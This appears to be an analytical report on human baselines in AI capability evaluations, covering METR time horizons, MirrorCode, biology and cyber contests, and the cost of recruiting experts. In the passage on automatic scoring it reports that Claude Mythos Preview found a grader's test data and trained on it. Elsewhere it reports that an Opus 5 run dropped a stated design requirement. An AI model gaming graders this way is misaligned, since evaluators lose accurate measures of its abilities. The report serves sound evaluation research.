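Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models' time horizons approached that length, METR needed harder tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the other 26.

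METR falls back on either an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66, use an expert's estimate because timed attempts were unavailable or had too few successes. If 26 of those are long tasks, about 40 are among the 197 shorter ones, and estimates cover about a fifth of the shorter tasks and 84% of the long ones, which matter most for the strongest models.

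| | Original suite (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5's time horizon | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 95% interval for Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
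| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Adding long tasks that hardly anyone had timed made METR's results look more precise. Partly because of these tasks, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR calculates these intervals by redrawing tasks and runs at random, so they don't account for possible errors in the estimated human times.

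The choice of tasks also affected the trend. METR found faster growth in time horizons since 2023 with the new suite, because the estimates for older models fell (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and those for newer models rose (by 55% for GPT-5). METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

By February 2026, the new suite was already too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. The model had also solved most of the tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't to estimate its ability. With so few failures, a changed result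 on one or two long tasks can move the 50% time horizon by many hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but still changed her mind about the pace of progress. In January she had expected the best time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, but by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. Even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, supports a modest version of this conclusion, since it is about what METR had estimated for the best model a few months earlier.

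On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### METR's November 2026 tasks

METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research and covers difficulty estimation and baselining in a separate appendix. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. This result applies to work with a checkable answer, and the models did worse on tasks that required judgement.

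The updated suite adds tasks that are estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, which is less than a work week of about 40 hours, so the new result depends on the added tasks and the estimates of their length.

The earlier suite gives some support to the doubling time of 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between the doubling times that METR calculated in January for models since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, going from 12 hours to 40 would take a little over six months, which is consistent with METR publishing its estimate for Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra being available by September. The support is weak because the starting figure of 12 hours could have been anywhere from 5 to 66.

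### MirrorCode

The programming task that Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours for $251 comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. Models have to rebuild 25 existing programs, including Unix utilities, data tools and cryptography software, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The model can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It has to work out how to structure the whole program by itself.

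Epoch AI tests each rebuilt program on hundreds or thousands of inputs and counts the task as solved only if every output matches the original program's exactly. On average, 34% of these tests are hidden from the model while it works, so it can't pass by storing a list of inputs and expected outputs. For its leaderboard, Epoch uses 15 medium and large programs and allows up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

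Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch believes one engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same, and it expects the most complex programs to take a person months.

A range this wide is reasonable for this kind of task. Writing 16,000 lines in two five-day weeks would require 1,600 lines a day, while writing them in 17 weeks would require about 190. How long a particular engineer takes may depend on whether they know bioinformatics and have built similar tools. An engineer could also write a shorter program, or spend far longer on testing than on writing.

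The time estimate also depends on the standard the work must meet. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only one on an unusual command for editing dates. Epoch considers these versions near-perfect, but the benchmark still counts the task as unsolved. An engineer who stopped at the same point would finish sooner than one who had to find and fix every mismatch, so a fair comparison must hold the person and the model to the same standard.

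The model was clearly cheaper, even at the low end of the estimate. Two to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 working hours, which at $100 an hour would cost 32 to 271 times as much as the model run.

The same range would be of little use for checking whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards once a model could do two months of expert work without help. Two months falls inside the range, so the developer could not tell from the gotree result whether the model had reached that level.

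The human estimate also doesn't correct for what the model already knew. The original programs are open-source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch found that models rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some that they seemed to have memorised. It concludes that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results but can't rule out some effect. An engineer who had read gotree's code might also finish faster than estimated.

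### Cyber ranges and other estimates

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses cyber ranges to test agents on long computer security tasks. These are simulated networks that an agent must attack through a chain of steps. The evaluators give the length of the whole attack in estimated expert hours. They also count the steps an agent completes, which doesn't depend on the time estimate.

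Dividing a task into steps can also make the estimate more accurate. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each estimated to take two hours with a typical error of one hour. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total of 20 hours has a typical error of about three hours (√10), or 16%. But if the estimator underestimates every step by half, the total is also too low by half. Experts who imagine an attack going smoothly could easily make this error, because they leave out the hours they would have spent on ideas that didn't work.

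Evaluators can also use a language model to make the estimates. In an analysis of software written with OpenAI's Codex, Epoch AI gave a model the history of a completed code change and asked how many hours one experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would have needed. Epoch repeated this for 20 code changes, giving the model more of the code and better tools for reading it, and the estimates differed by a median of 0%.

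That is good evidence that the estimates don't depend much on how much code the model sees, but the model could still be making the same mistake each time. Evaluators could check its accuracy by asking it to estimate how long people would take on tasks that have already been completed under timed conditions. They would also need to ensure that the model hadn't seen the recorded times in training.

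### How much do errors in human times matter?

METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, allows for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons changed a good deal more.

Random errors in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by only 14%, because a curve fitted to many tasks averages over times that are too long or too short. Systematic errors have a larger effect. If every human time is wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, all time horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then be as low as 17 or as high as 92.

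If the true human times are all c times as long as the recorded ones, log₂ t in the formula rises by log₂ c for every task, and every model's time horizon is multiplied by c. The ratios between models' horizons stay the same, so the doubling time doesn't change.

In the example of people who took 2, 4 and 8 hours, a fourth person worked for ten hours without success, so the task is probably harder than the 4-hour mean implies. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR itself warns that its times are too long for experts who know the code, and correcting for that would lower the horizons. The two corrections may partly cancel out, but nobody has established by how much.

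With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 represents about four months of progress.

| Source of uncertainty | Size | Equivalent progress at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed attempts | 28% to 47% | 1 to 2 months |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | factor of 2.3, either way | 4 months, either way |
| Human time for gotree, from lowest to highest | factor of 8.5 | 11 months |
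| Time horizon of Opus 4.6, from lowest to highest | factor of 12 | 13 months |

An error of four months may be tolerable in a forecast of when models will reach a given level. It is a bigger problem for a developer deciding whether the model it is about to release is above a threshold.

Errors that grow with task length could change the trend as well. Suppose the best time horizon rises from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings at four months each. If the one-hour times are right but the "16-hour" tasks really take eight hours, the horizon has doubled only three times, or once every 5.3 months. Such an error is realistic because most short tasks have measured times and most long tasks have estimates. If estimators tend to overstate how long the long tasks take, some of the apparent progress comes from the switch to estimated times.

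ErnestScribbler raises a related possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary baseliner would need. Correcting them would lengthen the times at the top of the scale and make recent progress look faster. This can't be tested with the available data, so ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

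### Does a longer task mean a harder one for AI?

Human completion times, even if measured perfectly, would be useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI, then fitted a flexible curve between that difficulty and human time. METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

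The relationship was close to METR's straight line across most of the range, but the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Increasing the time horizon tenfold from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than increasing it tenfold again to five hours.

The revised method changes the estimates most for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new methods nearly agree. The paper gives little reason to doubt METR's 2026 figures up to about a day, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could again become flat or steep for tasks beyond the current range. If month-long projects were barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from 40 hours to 160, which METR's chart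 would show as two doublings.

The kind of task also seems to matter. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports that METR found agents doing better on MirrorCode than on Time Horizon 1.1. METR suggested this may be because MirrorCode gives agents a precise specification they can check their work against, or because AI companies already train models on similar tasks. The post used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's older tasks on several properties, but concluded that simple, measurable properties don't describe well where current models excel.

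Rebuilding a known program may therefore be much easier for a model than doing research that would also take a person 40 hours, even if both time estimates are right. Outside software, human time can be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study that found a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos.

### What an estimated time can and can't replace

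Evaluators don't need exact human times to tell whether models are improving. Nguyen and Fithian calculated an ability score for each model before converting it into hours, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to track progress across many benchmarks, isn't expressed in a human unit either. METR needs human times to describe a model's ability as a week of work, so errors in those times affect that description more than they affect the trend.

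An estimated time is not a human baseline, because nobody has measured people's performance. It covers only an expert who finishes and leaves out how many would fail. In the FrontierMath competition, 15 of the 23 problems were not solved by any team, and an estimate of several hours per problem would not have predicted that. For a dangerous task, the success rate may matter more than the time, because an attack that any competent expert could complete in two weeks is a very different threat from one that only a few could complete at all.

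An estimate also can't replace the scores of people who partly succeed, or show how much better the best experts are than the average. Experts could guess these too, but each guess would need its own check against real attempts.

Evaluators who can't time people on every long task could time them on a random sample. Experts would estimate in advance how long every task takes, and the evaluators would compare those estimates with the measured times for the sample. If people took 1.5 times as long as the experts expected, the evaluators could multiply the other estimates by 1.5. The sample should be random because people are more likely to volunteer for, and finish, tasks that suit them.

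Even a small sample would help. Suppose the ratio of measured to estimated time typically varies by a factor of 2.3 between attempts. With one completed attempt at each of five tasks, the average ratio would typically be off by a factor of 2.3^(1/√5), or about 1.45. With 20 tasks, the error would fall to a factor of about 1.2. A person who stops after 60 hours has shown only that the task would have taken them longer, so failed attempts would make the calculation harder, and evaluators would have to report them beside the corrected times.

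## How are the best performers used as a yardstick?

Evaluators who can't pay people to work for weeks can strengthen a short test by choosing better people. They might set the bar at the 90th percentile of a group, the score that 90% of its members fall below. That score depends on who is in the group. Suppose contest entrants average 30 points on a test with a standard deviation of 20, job applicants average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and working specialists average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores 70 is at the 98th percentile of entrants, the 91st of applicants and the 84th of specialists.

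A percentile is meaningful only if the developer names the comparison group. SecureBio's percentiles on the Virology Capabilities Test are relative to virologists answering questions in their own fields. Anthropic's AI research tasks are harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview exceeded "top human performance thresholds" on them, but it expresses those thresholds in hours of human effort. The hours indicate how long the work would take someone who can do it, but not what share of engineers could do it at all. On a task that involves making a program run faster, for example, a 300-fold speed-up counts as 40 hours of work. Mythos Preview achieved 399-fold, and by July Anthropic had recorded 449-fold for Claude Opus 5.

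### How many people does it take to include the best?

Even when the group is well defined, a small sample may contain none of its best members. If evaluators pick n people at random, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the top share q of the population is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A random sample of 57 people has about a 44% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁷) of including at least one person from the top 1%. To be 95% sure of including one, evaluators need at least 299 people (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up).

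| Part of the population | Chance that 10 people include a member | Chance that 57 people include a member | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 65% | 99.8% | 29 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 94.6% | 59 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 44% | 299 |
| Top 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 2,995 |

A model that beats the best of 57 people has very probably beaten someone in the top 5%, but it's more likely than not that nobody from the top 1% took part.

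Percentiles below the very top are uncertain too. In a sample of 57 people, only about six score above the sample's 90th percentile. If the sample is random, the sixth-best score could lie from about the 81st to the 96th percentile of the whole population, with 95% confidence. A model that only just beats that score could therefore be behind almost a fifth of the population.

Evaluators rarely have a random sample. A famous employer or a prestigious contest attracts stronger people than a random sample would include, and a test that pays badly attracts weaker ones, so 299 is only a rough guide to how many people are needed for a claim about the top 1%.

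Luck also affects the top score. If ability and luck on a single attempt each vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score among 57 people would be about 33 points above the average, but the person who got it would average only about 16 points above on similar tests. A model that averaged 20 points above would be better than that person but still fall well short of the top score. Counting only the model's best run biases the comparison in the model's favor, because it gives the model several chances to be lucky.

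### Dyno's 57 participants

Both problems arise in one of the few top-percentile baselines that developers use in dangerous capability evaluations. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has given the same short problem to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic says they come from the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. It also calls them candidates, so many were probably applying for jobs. Dyno has never published the sequences or the objectives, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

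Contestants get a small set of RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, without being told what the number measures. They have to work out how the sequence affects the number, then predict the numbers for another set of sequences and design new sequences that should score as high as possible. Anthropic treats the task as an early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences, which is a step on many routes to a weapon, including making pathogens more dangerous and inventing toxins. Anthropic considers a good result necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has this ability.

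The prediction part uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the sequences with the true order. If there are m sequences and dᵢ is the gap between the predicted and true rank of sequence i, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

A perfect order scores 1, and a random order scores 0 on average. If a contestant ranks five sequences and swaps one neighbouring pair, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the score is 0.9. The design score is the true measurement of the best sequence the contestant proposed.

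Participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and Anthropic ran it eight times. Dyno graded people and models with the same rubric. Anthropic considers a result notable if a model's average over the eight runs is above the 75th percentile of participants, and even more notable if it is above the best participant's score.

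| Model | Results reported | Average design score | Average prediction score | Single run above the best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Above 75th percentile | Above 90th percentile | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Above 75th percentile | Above 90th percentile | Design |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Above 75th percentile | Above 75th percentile | Prediction of the best sequences |
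| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Above 75th percentile | Above 90th percentile | Prediction |

Opus 5's typical prediction score was higher than Mythos 5's, although Anthropic gave only the lower of the two percentile marks for Opus 5. Anthropic reported no average above the best participant's score for any of the four models, but each time it concluded that the model could match the top performers in the US labour market. The averages support a narrower claim, that the strongest models beat at least nine in ten of Dyno's participants on prediction and at least three in four on design.

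The single winning runs add little to this evidence. If a model were no better than a typical participant, each of its eight runs would be like another person's attempt, and one of them would rank first among all 65 attempts 12% of the time (8/65). Anthropic also checked several models on several measures, which made a lucky win more likely.

OpenAI used the same 57 scores for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, but reported the best of ten submissions, where Anthropic reported averages. *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that the best submission ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction, compared with Anthropic's 90th. A high best-of-ten score is easier to reach than a high average, since ten people picked at random from the same population would have a 40% chance of including someone in its top 5%. OpenAI's result is nearly as good as an average above the 95th percentile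 if all ten submissions scored about the same, but it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's averages if one was far ahead of the rest.

The makeup of the group also limits what a developer can claim. Some of the 57 took the test years before today's AI assistants existed, so their scores don't measure what they could do now. Leading specialists who were content with their jobs had little reason to take a company's test for job candidates, and they are the people a weapons programme would find hardest to replace.

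In June, Anthropic added two measures that better distinguish recent models: how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences, and the median score of all its designs. It kept the human benchmarks on the original measures because people had an incentive to maximise those. This is the right choice, because someone whose result depends on a single excellent sequence has no reason to make their other designs good, so a comparison of median designs would favour the model.

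A high percentile on a two-hour task may not carry over to a longer one. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 had similar results on Dyno's test, but they differed when Anthropic had them plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000. The goal was 30 proteins that bind to GDF-8, which regulates muscle, but not to the very similar GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 dropped the requirement to avoid GDF-11 and delivered 17 unranked designs, and another delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. There were only three runs, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model, but Anthropic counted them as a reason to judge Opus 5 the weaker model in biology.

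Dyno's participants never attempted a campaign like this, so nobody knows whether the top-ranked ones would have done better. Anthropic has also run a 24-hour version of the RNA task, in which each model starts with eight graded reports from earlier attempts. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model to improve on every measure when it had those reports. Anthropic did not compare the models with people, because none of the human participants had seen earlier attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which followed later that month, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's chemical and biological tests.

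### Hacking contests

Contests offer a much larger pool of human competitors than Dyno's, at almost no cost to the evaluator. People choose to enter, prizes and rankings motivate them to do well, and the organisers write new problems each time. Developers have used contests in areas as different as hacking and protein design. In protein design, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported a 40% success rate for Claude on one target, against 3.7% for human entrants.

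Anthropic entered Claude in seven cybersecurity contests in 2025. In five, teams solved separate puzzles, such as breaking into a program or decoding a message. In the other two, both part of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams protected a network against live attackers.

| Contest in 2025 | Claude's place | Teams | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDC western qualifier, February | 10th | 28 | – |
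| PicoCTF, March | 297th | 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | 30th | 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC western regional, March | 6th | 9 | – |
| PlaidCTF, April | not reported | not reported | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | not reported | not reported | 0 |
| Airbnb, June | 39th | about 180 | 15 of 30 |

The Hack The Box contest shows that when a contest is easy for the leaders, their ranks can depend more on speed than on ability. Claude solved all but one of the puzzles but came 30th overall and fourth of the eight AI teams. The Anthropic researcher responsible for it had started it 32 minutes late. If it had started on time and solved the same puzzles, it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams. The puzzle it missed was also the hardest for people, and only about 14% of the human teams solved it.

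Anthropic also ran several copies of Claude at once on different puzzles, an advantage that a human team can't easily match. For roughly the first 17 minutes after it started, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team.

In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 of the 30 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. As with time budgets, which ranking matters more depends on how long the attacker has.

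Entrants who barely try can inflate a model's percentile. Claude placed 297th at PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, which put it in the top 3% of the 10,460 teams. But 3,927 of those teams solved nothing, and among the other 6,533, Claude was in the top 5%. That is still a good result, though many teams that solved one easy puzzle may not have tried much harder than those that solved none. The problem is more extreme at PlaidCTF, where Claude solved nothing and so did about 70% of the teams. A developer could truthfully report that Claude did as well as most of the field there.

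Publishing the number of puzzles solved beside the rank would prevent this kind of misreading. Evaluators could also recalculate the percentile among only the teams that reached some minimum, such as a quarter of the puzzles. But those teams would all have shown some skill and effort, so the new percentiles wouldn't be comparable with those for all entrants.

The defence contests had a different weakness, in that Claude and the human teams didn't face the same task. In the February qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than they targeted the human teams. In the March regional, Claude didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the full set-up.

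All of these results are more than a year old, and the scores of zero at PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier don't show what current models can do. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic limited access to it.

### Mathematics, Kaggle and programming

School and university mathematics contests provide the same kind of baseline with cleaner scoring. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on problems soon after their release, to reduce the risk that the answers were in the training data. It compared the models with the top 1% of human entrants.

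| 2025 contest | Top 1% of entrants | o4-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 84.4% | 91.7% |
| SMT | 77.0% | 88.7% |
| HMMT | 66.8% | 82.5% |

The model beat the top 1% in all three contests, but only students enter them, not professional mathematicians. The contests also require only a final answer. On the same year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, none of the models tested reached 25%. A model could therefore outscore the best students at finding answers and still be poor at the proofs that the strongest of them go on to write. Models have improved greatly since then, as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath's research-level problems shows.

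Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, publishes rankings that evaluators can use after a contest ends. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned 75 finished Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents and awarded each agent the medal its score would have earned. OpenAI's o1-preview earned at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each, and in 34.1% with eight. Later agents have won medals in more than half of the competitions.

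A medal depends on how a competitor ranks against the other entrants, who change from one competition to the next. On Kaggle, a bronze requires a place in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams enter, but in the top 10% when 1,000 or more do. MLE-bench also compares agents with fixed rankings from past competitions. The people in those rankings had weeks or months and used the methods available at the time, while an agent has 24 hours and may have been trained on the winning solutions. If a new agent wins more medals than an old one, that is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that the new agent would win medals against people competing now.

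Automatic scoring needs checking as well. In one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, the company caught Mythos Preview finding the grader's test data and training its forecasting model on it. Kaggle would disqualify a team that did this, so an agent's medals should count only if someone has checked how it won them.

Live programming contests avoid the problem of frozen rankings. Of these, the AtCoder World Tour final for heuristic programming, held in Tokyo in July 2025, has probably come closest to a true top-performer baseline. Its 12 human finalists had qualified through their results over a season, and they had ten hours to write the best program they could for a problem with no known perfect solution. OpenAI's entry came second, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest with more than 800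 entrants. The Tokyo field was much smaller, but all of its human finalists had already beaten hundreds of others.

In September 2025, AI systems also attempted the problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals under the contest's five-hour limit. OpenAI's system solved all 12, the best student team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Each of the 139 student teams had three members sharing one computer, a handicap that no employer or attacker would impose on their own team. The contest also could not measure how much better OpenAI's system was than the students, because the system solved every problem.

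### Ten professionals on a live network

The best people often have no reason to enter a contest, and many can't enter the collegiate finals because they have left university. Researchers can recruit paid professionals instead. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten penetration testers, specialists whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. The testers and several AI agents searched for flaws on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and the researchers scored each contestant on the valid flaws it found. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

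The setting is much closer to a real attack than a set of puzzles with known solutions, and nobody entered just to look around. But ten people are too few to rank an agent precisely. If ARTEMIS were only as good as a typical penetration tester, it would still have an 18% chance (2/11) of finishing first or second against ten of them. One of the ten professionals beat it, so the share of all such professionals who are better could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Ten testers picked at random would also have a 35% chance of including nobody from the top tenth of their profession, in which case the agent was not compared with anyone a top-percentile baseline is supposed to represent.

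## What do strong baselines cost, who takes part, and what makes them try?

Recruiting 299 specialists instead of ten, or employing ten for a month, multiplies the cost of a baseline. Short baselines are cheap. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people programming with an AI agent, paid 45 experts about $40 each, $1,800 in total, and spent another $480 on software subscriptions. Lee calculated that a single attempt at a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time work, would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour.

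### A budget for month-long tasks

If an evaluator wants three successful attempts at each of twenty 160-hour tasks, then even if nobody fails, the work will take 9,600 hours, or almost five years for one full-time employee.

| Design | Hours if every attempt succeeds | Cost if every attempt succeeds | Cost if half of attempts fail after 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success on one task, at $50 an hour | 160 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
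| Three successes on each of 20 tasks, at $50 | 9,600 | $480,000 | $960,000 |
| The same, at $200 | 9,600 | $1.92 million | $3.84 million |
| The same, at $200, with teams of four | 38,400 | $7.68 million | $15.36 million |

The $50 rate and the 160-hour task come from Lee's article. The numbers of tasks and attempts, the team size, the $200 rate and the 50% failure rate are assumptions. The failure rate is close to METR's on shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted 286 successes in 558 attempts on METR's two longer task suites, where few tasks took more than eight hours. The success rate was often below 50% on the longest of those tasks, so a 50% failure rate may be too low for a month-long task.

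The $200 rate is close to what METR has advertised for successful baseliners. Its undated recruitment advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offers $100 an hour. Anyone who completes the task gets a bonus of $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average, and the fastest person to complete it gets another $100 for each of those hours. If three people all complete a task, their pay averages $183 an hour.

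The cost of failures depends on when people stop. If a share s of attempts succeed, a successful attempt costs c, and a failed one costs a fraction f of that, then:

expected cost per success = c × (1 + f(1 − s)/s)

If half of attempts fail, all at the end, each success costs 2c. If the failed attempts stop halfway, each success costs 1.5c. If only a quarter of attempts succeed and the rest run to the end, each success costs 4c. An evaluator can limit the total cost by allowing at most three attempts per task. At a 50% success rate, however, all three attempts fail on one task in eight, so two or three of the 20 tasks would have no measured human time.

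Actual spending has been much lower than these totals because the tasks were shorter. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors said METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining. The paper lists 2,529 hours of human attempts, so METR paid roughly $59 an hour, or more than $500 for each of the 286 successful attempts.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 researchers to set a human baseline for *TasteVal*, which tests how well models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and only the best attempt counted. An average run cost $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour, so it covered at most about 76 paid hours. If each researcher made one run, the whole baseline cost about $219,000, or an average of about $27,000 for each task's human score.

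Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run and used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the researchers, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison favored the researchers, because their score was the best of several attempts while the model's was an average over six runs per task. But with only eight tasks, the interval is wide enough that the model's lead could be small. Narrowing the interval would require more tasks, each with its own expensive baseline.

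### Finding the people

A large AI company could afford any budget in the table, but a specialist with a job would still need to find a free month. Lee expects that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt tasks lasting several weeks. Even a reasonably large field can have only a handful of top specialists who are available and eligible. As an invented example, suppose a field has 1,000 specialists and the evaluator wants the top tenth. If one in ten of those 100 can spare a month, and half of them pass security checks and accept the secrecy rules, five people remain.

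Evaluators have mostly recruited through contacts and offered work that people can fit around a job. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that METR recruited baseliners for HCAST, the larger of its two longer suites, mainly through its staff's professional networks. About 140 engineers made 563 attempts, an average of four each. In its advertisement, METR asks for at least 16 hours of work. Applicants don't need formal credentials but instead complete a paid trial task that takes 15 minutes to eight hours.

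A trial task is better evidence of skill than a degree, but it doesn't make the group representative. Witkin objects that nobody can generalise to all software engineers from about three people per task who come from one social network. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's Rein argues that a random sample of the public would be useless because those people would never do such work. METR wants people who would ordinarily be given the job. That is the right target, but METR's contacts may be faster or slower than the average professional, so Witkin's objection still applies. An author of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), accepts that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners.

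Rein also helped build GPQA, a set of difficult science questions released in 2023. Its makers used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to hire 61 people who had or were studying for doctorates, and paid them about $95 an hour. Hiring this way works for questions that take less than an hour each. SecureBio found virologists by email and at a conference. Its $37,000 grant for testing a group of experts would pay a team of four for only about 46 hours each, at $200 an hour and with nothing spent on staff.

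The researchers in *TasteVal* had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Evaluators who can't hire people already working on a problem can use paid reading time to make up for some of the missing background.

Recruitment is harder in hazardous fields. Evaluators have to vet participants, and even a trusted participant's detailed plan for making a pathogen is dangerous. Participants cannot publish their secret work or discuss it with colleagues, so they get little professional credit. Laws further limit who can take part and what they can be told. In the United States, for instance, researchers need federal approval to handle the most dangerous pathogens, and export controls can restrict what an evaluator may share with foreign experts. A baseline for a state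 weapons programme would require people who have worked in one, and very few of them could legally describe what they know.

Even in software, METR's ban on language models excludes programmers who refuse to work without AI.

### The dispute over METR's baseliners

People who agree to take part may still not try as hard as they would at work. METR has published enough about its baseliners to allow some debate about how hard they tried.

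The baseliners succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. Kwa and colleagues also give totals of about 460 and 454 attempts elsewhere in the paper, which would make the success rate 62% or 63%. When they calculated the baseliners' time horizon by the method they use for models, it came to about 1.5 hours. The expected figure was around eight hours, because METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of more than two hours in 2025, so it was already ahead of the baseliners by this measure.

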